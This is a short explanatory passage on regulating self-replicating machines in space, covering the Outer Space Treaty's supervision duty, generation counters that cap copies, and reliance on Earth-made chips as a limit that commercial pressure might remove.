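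Replicating machines in space would be easier to regulate while launching them is still difficult. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for authorising and continually supervising what their companies do in space. It does not mention self-replication, and governments would find it hard to keep supervising machines built by other machines. A government could require a counter that stops each line from replicating after a fixed number of generations. With a limit of ten doublings, for example, a single machine could produce a population of at most 1,024. The limit would hold only as long as every copy kept the counter intact.

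A more dependable limit would be to make the machines need a part they cannot produce. Lunar factories that imported their chips from Earth could expand only as fast as people shipped the chips. SpaceX's plans already have this feature, for practical reasons. But if making chips on the Moon became cheaper than shipping them, the owners would have a strong commercial reason to remove the limit.
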